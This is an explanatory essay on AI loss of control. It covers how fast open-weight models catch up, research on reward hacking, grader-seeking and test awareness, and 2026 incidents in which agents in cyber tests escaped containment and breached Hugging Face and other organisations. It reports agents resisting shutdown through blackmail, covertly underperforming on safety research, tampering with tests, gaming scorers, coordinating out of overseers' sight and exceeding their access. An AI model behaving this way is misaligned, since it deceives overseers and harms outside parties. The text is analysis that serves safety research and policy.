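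Another source of savings may be distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Egypt Independent reported that a White House official, Michael Kratsios, claimed Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. Moonshot denies this and credits changes to its model's architecture. China's commerce ministry replied that many American companies have distilled Chinese models too, according to a statement on the website of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

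Reuters' sources give some reason to think that distillation matters, whoever is right about K3. They attributed part of the delay to Z.ai's next flagship model to better defences against distillation. One said that Moonshot had turned to Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy from. One careful developer therefore cannot stop the practice alone. Chan expects these defences to slow minor updates first, because distilled answers are most useful in post-training, whereas a shortage of compute has more effect on the pre-training of new flagships.

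Theft would be faster than either route, since a stolen copy of the weights works as well as the original. The thief would still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it. In March 2023, somebody leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA, an early model, online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. Chip controls do little against theft, and the November rule formally removed an American export control on closed weights that BIS had already said it would not enforce.

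### A worked example: when would everyone have it?

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 a company releases a closed model with a new and dangerous ability to break into computer networks. If open-weight models lag closed ones by 4–7 months, as AISI estimates, one would have a similar ability between May and August 2027. If the lag is ten months, the longest estimate, that would happen in November.

From then on, money would stop few attackers. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, against $85 with the closed models it compared. Built-in refusals would not stop many attackers either, because anyone with a model's weights can often train the refusals away. By about January 2028, a model with this ability might run on a home computer, since Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of frontier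 models within a year or less.

Events in 2026 fit this timetable less closely. In April, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. With a lag of 4–7 months, open-weight models would reach that level between August and November.

Kimi K3, released in July, already had some of the cyber capability of the best closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, and the best closed models in six or seven. On a harder test of writing working attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 gained full control in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average.

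Whether K3 counts as having the ability depends on how reliably it must succeed. If its true success rate is one in ten, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Real networks are harder to attack than the simulation, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so failed attempts had no consequences.

The useful warning time may be longer or shorter than the lag. Developers have models for a while before they release them, so a government that tests a model at that stage gains time. Publishers can also wait, as Z.ai did when it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But the warning time starts only when somebody notices the danger, so it is shorter if they notice late.

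### Control over use and control over building

Publishing a model's weights lets many people use it, but it does not make them frontier developers. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues in a footnote that these people cannot improve on the model as a leading laboratory could, because they lack the compute and the next model will need more of it.

Because few actors can build the most capable AI, governments can limit who uses a particular dangerous ability for perhaps four to ten months after it first appears in a closed model, or for less if somebody steals the weights. Defenders can use this time to repair software and prepare, so the delay is most relevant to misuse.

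Control over who builds the most capable systems should last longer, and it matters most for forms of loss of control that first appear at the frontier. Even so, a single government acting alone would not have long. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too, they thought the next actor would probably need a couple of years. A strict chip rule might extend the six months, but it could also push Chinese developers towards publishing their models' weights. Chan told Scientific American, in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, that limited compute makes this strategy more attractive because a company can spread its influence without having enough hardware to serve every user itself.

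How long the American advantage lasts will depend largely on Chinese chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 will be critical for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If it can, withholding American chips will no longer keep the number of frontier developers small, and governments that want to keep it small will need China's agreement.

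## Why could a developer with good intentions still lose control?

OpenAI's founders promised to share what it built when they announced the organisation in December 2015. The journalist Steven Levy asked two of them, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, whether this would help a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most people are good, and that many AI systems in many hands would restrain the occasional bad actor. He was more worried about a single system far more powerful than everything else, because nothing could counteract it if Dr. Evil got hold of it or if it went "off the rails".

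In *Should AI Be Open?*, Scott Alexander (2015) objected that discussing who would use a superintelligence assumes that anybody could control it. He thought we should celebrate if even Dr. Evil managed to, because any usable level of control would be more than we have a right to expect. He imagined instead a race between Dr. Good, who knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test his own for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because testing takes time, and if Dr. Good publishes his research, Dr. Amoral can use it.

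Neither developer is trying to kill anybody, but even Dr. Good may fail to keep an AI under control. Alexander pointed out that Google's engineers had spent years perfecting Google Maps, and it still occasionally gave directions that led off a cliff. Google can fix those errors, but a system more powerful than its makers might resist their attempts to correct it.

Alexander's case rested partly on a "hard takeoff", in which AI might go from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond the human level in a month. Progress since then has been more gradual, and several companies now have models of roughly similar ability, which is closer to what OpenAI's founders expected. Developers can still lose control at this slower pace, which mainly gives them more time to find their mistakes.

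### Five steps, and Cotra's fictional company

The argument that good intentions are not enough has five steps:

1. Training rewards what the developer can measure, which is not quite what the developer wants.
2. Several different aims can produce the same rewarded behaviour, so good scores do not show which aim a system has learned.
3. Tests cannot reproduce the situations in which a failure would matter most.
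4. A capable system may behave well in tests because it recognises them as tests.
5. Some failures leave no chance to correct the system and try again.

Conclusion: a developer who means well and tests its system may still release something it cannot control, and find out too late.

There is good experimental evidence for the first two steps and some for the third and fourth, though not for the most worrying versions of those two. The fifth step is conjecture when applied to humanity as a whole.

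Ajeya Cotra stated the argument most fully among early writers in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). Cotra imagined a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex on a wide variety of tasks, such as software development, novel-writing and forecasting. People score Alex's work, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Magma means no harm, and it tests Alex and corrects any bad behaviour it finds.

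But the people who score Alex have blind spots, so a misleading answer sometimes scores best. Alex learns how its training works and does whatever earns a high score, which usually means being helpful and honest. When Magma catches a lie and penalises it, Alex may learn only to avoid lies that Magma would catch. Magma then puts many copies of Alex to work on research that people can no longer follow. The copies can now get higher rewards by seizing control of the rewards than by pleasing people, and Magma cannot stop them.

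The condition in Cotra's title matters because she was describing what might happen if a company relied on the most straightforward methods. She left open whether better methods would prevent it.

### Rewarding what can be measured

A developer can only reward a model for what a rater approves of or what a program can check, which may not match what the developer wants. Sometimes even that reward is set up wrongly. The earlier example of an honest slip, OpenAI's reversed reward, happened in 2019 during the training of GPT-2, an early language model. A reversed reward would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also reversed a second term, meant to keep the model close to ordinary English, and the two errors together left the text fluent. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so with the reward reversed, the model learned to write exactly that while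 the researchers slept.

That mistake was easy to see the next day, but reward hacking is harder to spot because the model scores highly without doing the task as intended, for instance by tampering with the tests that check its code. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that reward hacking is no longer a collection of isolated bugs, since large models can reason about how their developers evaluate them.

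Penalising the cheating that a monitor detects can backfire. Monitors make mistakes, so the penalty also favours cheating that the monitor misses, as Hu, Ward and colleagues explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (2026). Their alternative confines what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of weights, which they delete after training. This prevented cheating in their experiments, including some that the monitors could not detect, but they tried it only with small models and simple monitors.

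When a model is caught cheating less often, its developer may have removed the cheating or may have taught the model to cheat less visibly. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is real progress. Only months earlier, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had found more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. But these findings cover only detected cheating, so other evidence is needed to show whether developers are solving this as an ordinary engineering problem.

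### Different aims behind the same behaviour

Suppose raters press a thumbs-up button whenever an answer makes them happy. One model learns to make people happy, and another learns to get the button pressed. As long as happiness and button presses always occur together, both models behave identically and get the same score, so training doesn't favor the first. The coin-collecting agent had the same ambiguity, and its developers had to move the coin to find out which goal it had learned.

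Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope think this worry is exaggerated. Their main argument, in *AI is easy to control* (2023), is that developers have more control over AI than parents or employers have over people. Parents and employers cannot read or edit a brain, yet most children grow up to share much of their parents' morality. A developer can inspect every number in a neural network, adjust all of them towards the behaviour it wants, and repeat its experiments as often as it likes. Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, which Steven Byrnes considers much too low in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023).

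This is a serious argument, and it helps explain why today's models are mostly cooperative. But developers can see every number in a model without knowing what the numbers mean. If two aims produce the same approved behaviour, adjusting the numbers towards that behaviour does not help developers choose between them. The comparison with people is not entirely reassuring, since drug addicts learn to stimulate their brain's reward system directly.

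*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model follows its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, or the people it is meant to serve. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They trained the model further on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides that treated a claim about what the grader rewards as fact. If they had simply told the model, it might have disbelieved the claim or taken it for a test.

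For each comparison they trained two copies. One learned that the grader rewards a certain way of writing lists in Python while users prefer another way, and the other copy learned the reverse. If f is one of the two styles, the measure is

gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f and users oppose it) − (rate of f when users prefer f and the grader opposes it)

The gap is positive if the model sides with its grader, negative if it sides with users, and zero if it ignores both. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap tended to grow in the grader's favour during training. When the researchers set users against OpenAI's leadership instead, the gap changed comparatively little. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to its grader in particular, rather than to authority in general.

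*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports the results of an honesty test. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it could not finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
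|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both cases, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader favored. The late checkpoint could look very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it had learned about its grader.

Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please either users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. For a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack, the gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

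The result is good evidence for the second step, but it covers only coding tasks, and the o3 checkpoints had not had the safety training that developers normally add before release. The invented documents may also have had side effects. At the early checkpoint, both sets made the model break fewer promises than before, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often.

Developers may also be able to teach a model the right aim directly. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes a study by Chloe Li and colleagues in which two identical models learned the same preferences about cheese. One had first read documents that attributed the preferences to pro-American values, and the other had read documents that attributed them to affordability. The first then leaned towards pro-American policy positions, while the second preferred affordable products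 in unrelated fields such as fashion. This supports the second step, because models taught the same behaviour learned different aims, but it also shows that developers can influence which aim a model learns.

In the study's main safety test, agents learned that they were about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent it through blackmail or espionage. Having one model first read the reasons for its values cut its rate of harmful behaviour from 54% to 7%. The researchers have not tested whether this reduction lasts through heavy reinforcement learning, the kind of training that made o3 follow its grader.

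### How habits spread that nobody rewarded

A model can also pick up habits that its developer never rewarded, as long as they tend to accompany success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread through a population. Its main term is

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, w measures how much training multiplies that kind of answer, and w̄ is the average of w. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when w and z tend to rise together.

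For example, suppose that in 20% of its answers a model tries to guess what the grader wants. These answers succeed 60% of the time, and the others 50%. If training makes each kind of answer more common in proportion to its success, the covariance between guessing and success is 0.016 and the average success rate, w̄, is 0.52. The share of guessing therefore rises by 0.016/0.52, or about three percentage points, in the first round. After ten rounds it reaches 61%, although guessing was never part of the reward.

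In the study's simplest experiment, the reward depended only on an action's quality, and the researchers gave some actions a trait that did not affect the reward. The trait spread when it was positively correlated with quality and declined when the correlation was negative. It could not spread if no action had it to begin with. This suggests looking for bad habits before reinforcement learning makes them more common.

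Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a broader framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of compute, favours strategies that work on every task, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. A trick that helps with one kind of task is practised only on those tasks, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help on all of them. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if the tasks are varied enough.

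Developers also use varied training to try to make models reliable, so this would be an awkward trade-off. But varied training should also strengthen arithmetic and careful reasoning, since they too are useful everywhere. Measuring how much of the benefit goes to reward-seeking would take experiments on large models, not just the toy model.

In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Standard safety training made it behave well in ordinary conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

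The researchers partly fixed the problem by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. Cheating was then no longer linked to disobedience, and much less of the other misbehaviour followed. Højmark and colleagues caution that models trained this way can still generalise badly. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that another possible fix, training a model on synthetic documents, did not protect it against misalignment from reward hacking.

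Good behaviour can spread too. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training* reports that OpenAI added a little training in traits such as truthfulness and concern for human wellbeing, and the model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks. Training on health questions alone also reduced the model's cheating in other areas. A careful developer can therefore benefit from the same spread of habits that endangers a careless one, but it is hard to know which habits a particular training run is spreading.

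### Tests and the situations that matter

A developer can test whether a model cheats on coding tasks, but cannot safely give the model a real opportunity to take over a data centre. The developer has to judge that risk from simulations and milder misbehaviour.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, make the best case that this can work. They score a model on misaligned motive (M), harm-enabling capability (C) and monitoring evasion (E), using 29 evaluation tasks, and multiply the results:

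loss-of-control score = M × C × E

They then gave 13 models 400 simulated cases in which an agent could pursue a harmful goal. They counted a case as a failure only if the agent achieved the goal and a monitoring model missed it. The scores predicted the average failure rates well, with a correlation of 0.84. Capability alone did not explain the results, since GPT-5.2 failed much less often than the similarly capable Gemini 3 Pro.

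This is encouraging for regulators, who could use fairly cheap tests to decide which models need closer attention. But with only 13 models, the usual 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, and several of the models belong to the same family. More importantly, the study shows that some tests predict the results of other tests, but not that either kind predicts what a model would do with real power.

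Developers also need to know how future models will behave. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says the organisation has made evaluations its second priority because they cannot show what the next generation of models will do. Pope is more optimistic here too. According to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, he won a $50,000 essay prize for criticising the idea of a "sharp left turn", in which AI suddenly becomes much more capable across many fields and departs from human values. If capability grows smoothly, tests of current models should be more useful for predicting how later ones will behave. But behaviour could still change abruptly, because a model may start to act differently once it can tell that a particular action would succeed.

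A developer's tests can miss a fault it didn't expect, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026), a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's account. Researchers noticed that when Astra helped them with safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. OpenAI's monitors had not flagged this as misalignment. The company built a test for the fault only after researchers noticed it, presenting otherwise matched coding tasks as either safety research or capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden requirements when the tasks were presented as safety research and 16% when they were presented as capabilities work.

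Marcus Williams of OpenAI suggested a possible innocent explanation, which is that Astra finds such tasks suspicious but does not want to refuse openly. The gap grew by half when the instructions told Astra to be careful. If he is right, an attempt to make the model cautious may have made it worse at the work meant to keep AI safe. That would still be misalignment, and it could happen without a hostile model or a badly motivated company.

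### Good behaviour because somebody is watching

Tests become less informative if a model can recognise them. OpenAI acknowledges that alignment test results have already been affected by models' awareness that they are being tested, and that reasoning about being tested increased during o3's capability training. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". They also note that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

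Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is sound if an unsound model could recognise the test and pass it too. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that its model is sound, and that a sound model passes a certain test 99% of the time. A pass raises the developer's confidence to about 95% if an unsound model would pass half the time, but only to 90.1% if an unsound model would recognise the test and pass 98% of the time. Passing a hundred such tests would help less than it seems to, because the model's ability to recognise them could explain every pass.

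The behaviour in these examples is far from that of a model that has a secret plan and waits for its chance. The models often revealed what they were doing in their written reasoning, and recognising a test does not by itself show bad intentions. Apollo Research itself considers it an open question whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default, and whether training against such preferences will fail.

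A developer could have a problem even if the model has no secret plan, though. A model that only does what its grader rewards has no particular reason to behave well where there is no grader, or where the grader is easy to fool. The experiments on o3 give some support to this milder version of the fourth step. The version in which a model conceals a lasting aim of its own throughout training remains much more speculative.

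### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Engineers usually learn from failure. When a bridge collapses, investigators find out why, and later bridges are better. The last step of the argument is that developers could not learn this way from a bad enough loss of control. According to Huang and colleagues, loss of control is fully observable only afterwards, when it may be too late to restore control.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the kind of human-feedback training that Cotra's fictional company uses, thinks this is a real danger. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he describes an AI takeover as one where you or I would have as little chance of stopping the AI systems as of stopping the US military. He considers the available fixes promising but partial, and argues that developers may need to slow down or stop.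 His reasons are much the same as Cotra's, but he can now point to models that actually cheat, and to penalties for cheating that sometimes led them to cheat more cleverly.

Developers release models gradually and can withdraw them, so they should see small failures before large ones, and most failures will probably be reversible. These safeguards are less effective if the small failures have different causes from the large ones, or if each fix removes the visible symptom but not the cause.

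Another possible safeguard is Altman's answer to Levy, that many AI systems could restrain one that went wrong. But a million copies of one model have the same weights, and therefore the same faults, so they cannot check one another as a million people can. Models from different companies are more independent, though less so if the companies train them in similar ways and reward similar things.

Nobody knows how likely a permanent loss of control is, because it has never happened and no experiment could safely cause it. The closest evidence comes from smaller failures outside the laboratory, which people reversed.

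## What happened when developers lost control of their systems in 2026?

The best-documented case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could break into computer systems, to decide what safeguards they needed. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. Agents running on both models got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

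OpenAI had reduced the safeguards because its usual filters, which block dangerous cyber work, would have hidden what the models could do. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, describes reducing safeguards as routine for such tests and gives enough dates to follow the company's decisions.

### Ten weeks of warnings

| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
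| May | During training, agents start leaving messages for one another and reach the internet without permission. | An internal team notices some of this late in the month. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about a cyber test. | Responders trace the activity to the test. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage of an internal service, and investigators find that agents have taken administrator-level control of it. | Staff take the service offline, cancel credentials and close the weaknesses they have found. |
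| 7 July | Cyber tests resume. | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. | Nobody at OpenAI notices. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach, without knowing who is behind it. | The next day, OpenAI gets in touch as a customer to ask whether the breach affects its own data. |
| 19 July | Another alert goes off. Agents have by now gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. | Staff investigate, begin stopping the tests and, on 20 July, connect the activity to Hugging Face. |
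| 21 July | | OpenAI discloses its involvement. |

The decision on 27 June to let the run continue is the hardest to explain, and OpenAI does not give its reasons. The responders had already worked out that agents were using an internal service as an improvised message board. Eight days later, the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), although others in the company had seen it at least twice, in late May and in June.

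In early July, staff closed the weaknesses they knew about, but the research model had trained during the weeks when its agents could exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. On 8 July, a day after tests resumed, the agents found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet.

The agents then ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected credentials and copied four private code repositories. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened. Once staff understood what was happening, they could stop it, but that also took time. They removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and by 23 July they believed they had shut down everything running on that family of models. They found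 one more version on 29 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Hindsight is a fair excuse for missing the first odd messages in May, which would have been easy to overlook in the records of a huge training run. It is a weaker excuse for July, when tests resumed two days after investigators found that agents controlled part of the company's infrastructure.

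### The outside investigation

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR and Redwood Research both published, focuses on the week of the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them used the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

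These were a small share of all the agents, but few of the others seem to have found the board. Of the 533 agents active on it while the attack was gathering pace, more than 90% quickly joined in, even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. The share might not have been as high among all the agents, since those that found the board had usually been looking for a way to cheat already, often because their task was impossible.

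OpenAI had not meant to set impossible tasks, but its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the work, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were produced, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

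The investigation had several limits. OpenAI chose which dates it covered and could remove non-public information. The investigators say that nothing OpenAI removed was important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. A small part of the relevant activity was missing from their data. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

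The investigators did not examine OpenAI's own response, including why staff let the run continue in June or resumed testing in July. This is the most important limit for judging OpenAI as an organisation. The account of what the agents did is partly independent, but the account of who knew about it, and when, comes from OpenAI.

### Anthropic, Meta and a shared contractor

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations in three incidents. These involved six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic had reviewed. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.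 By September, Anthropic counted seven runs across the four incidents, and four of those runs had attacked the same company.

In all four incidents, Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the case that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen real systems ran the package during the hour or so before the library removed it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

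Such cases are easy to miss. With six in 141,006 runs, a reviewer who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding at least one. A company that checks a sample of its tests could honestly report that it had seen nothing wrong.

Meta's count is smaller, with one model breaching one outside organisation, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Meta confirmed the case to Fortune (2026) and, like Anthropic, traced it to unintended internet access in a test. The figure comes from a short press statement, whereas Anthropic published a detailed report. Ticong (2026) noted in *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* that Meta planned to publish more once it had established the facts. US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive with concerns about how the company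 authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

The same outside testing company, Irregular, was involved in both the Meta case and the first three Anthropic incidents. Simon Willison, a programmer who keeps a running log of such cases, lists two more that involved Irregular, one with an OpenAI model and one with Google's Gemini (Willison 2026). Gemini broke into three companies in May. Google knew by July but considered the harm too small to require an announcement, and it disclosed the break-ins only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* contacted it. Four competing developers had hired the same contractor, and similar mistakes affected all of them.

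Government testers can make mistakes too. From 25 to 28 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK's AI Security Institute ran cyber tests with safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. Across 122 attempts, it found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, including malicious emails to real people. The attacks failed, but the institute had still created a risk it was supposed to be measuring, and government inspection is a large part of most plans to control a few developers.

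More cases became public in the autumn. In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public software library, in May. OpenAI had not disclosed the attack. On 9 October, Anthropic reported a set of less serious cases. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* says these included a false tip about a homicide and 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website. Anthropic said the cases had minimal effect on the outside world. But they suggest that early counts of such incidents are likely too low, because companies keep finding more when they search more widely.

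### A security failure or an early loss of control?

Many security specialists would see a familiar problem here. McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, argues that the OpenAI case was mainly about containment, and that the security fundamentals of the past three decades still decide the outcome. Good evidence supports this view. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if its tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software its customers normally get. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also points to missed warnings and gaps in governance, which are familiar from ordinary security failures.

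These incidents can also be read as early cases of loss of control. In an ordinary breach, a human attacker chooses the target, but here the systems being tested chose it, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face or the organisations in Anthropic's cases. Better containment would have helped, but OpenAI had repaired some of its containment in early July, and the agents got around it within a day.

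Both companies moved towards this second reading as they learned more. OpenAI (2026) first announced a security incident, then concluded about five weeks later, as CyberScoop reported, that alignment had failed as much as security. Anthropic initially thought its cases were closer to an operational failure, because the models' written reasoning described the internet as a simulation. In September it said it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

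Anthropic had changed its mind partly because of an experiment. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic describes two faults: reasoning biased towards carrying on, and a reckless willingness to keep trying to finish the task despite possible harm.

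The results for the other models were mixed. Claude Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack when the researchers added clues that it had no authorisation, so clearer instructions might have prevented that incident. When the researchers reran the incident involving Anthropic's internal research model, the model carried on in most attempts. It had originally stopped once it identified its target as real, which initially encouraged Anthropic, but the reruns suggest that this may have been luck.

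Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it concluded from that reasoning that the target was simulated. This complicates the reading of the incidents as ordinary security failures, because monitoring is supposed to be a separate layer of defence, and here the monitor would have made the same mistake as the model.

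Anthropic found no sign that Claude had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents tried to deceive the automatic scorer, but OpenAI saw little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. Stix and colleagues set the line between a deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion in damage, and nobody has reported damage anywhere near that amount.

The two readings are compatible, because the first explains how the agents were able to get out and the second explains why they used the opportunity as they did. The middle definition of loss of control requires that regaining control be difficult or impossible. The OpenAI case falls somewhat short of that, and the others fall well short. They are still warnings, and OpenAI calls its own case a "warning shot". The most troubling part is that OpenAI's staff could have stopped the agents at any time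 from May onwards, but for most of that period they did not realise they needed to.

### Where the companies stood on the ladder

Nobody at these companies is known to have wanted the break-ins or to have been practically certain that they would happen. That leaves recklessness, negligence and blameless accident, and which of these applies to OpenAI depends on the date.

In early May, OpenAI could reasonably be surprised that agents had begun leaving messages for one another. By the end of the month, a team had seen both the messages and the forbidden internet access, and a careful organisation would have made sure the people in charge of security heard about both. Failing to do so was negligent in the everyday sense, though not necessarily in the legal one.

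The decisions of 27 June and 7 July come closer to recklessness, which requires consciously taking a risk. The staff who resumed the tests knew that agents had taken control of an internal service, but they thought they had fixed the problem, and their leaders did not know how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI as a whole had most of the information needed to see the danger, but perhaps no single person there did. Negligence is therefore the best description on the public evidence. Records showing that someone had understood the risk and continued in order to save time would make it recklessness.

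Anthropic and Meta seem less culpable, since a contractor's mistake had opened the connection without their knowledge. But Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access without properly checking. It acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. Relying on one unchecked barrier while testing a system's ability to break through barriers is probably negligent too, though less clearly so than ignoring an alert.

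The institute in the UK knew that its agents had internet access and no cyber filters, and it could have learned from OpenAI's example. Its conduct may therefore have been more culpable than Anthropic's, although it did less harm.

### Why careful organisations miss warnings

Sociologists studied this kind of failure long before AI agents existed. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents even if everyone is competent. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators cannot easily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little time to step in. Perrow called these accidents normal, even if they are rare, because they result from how the system is built.

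The OpenAI case has both properties. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but the danger came largely from agents finding one another. After one posted a working method on 11 July, hundreds of others switched to the attack that day, which is too fast for a human team that needs a day to investigate an alert.

Perrow's theory explains the week of the attack better than the two months before it. The operators he describes typically have minutes to respond to a confusing failure. OpenAI's staff had from late May to early July to respond, and the alerts worked. If the whole episode had been a normal accident, the company could have learned little from it except to run fewer such tests.

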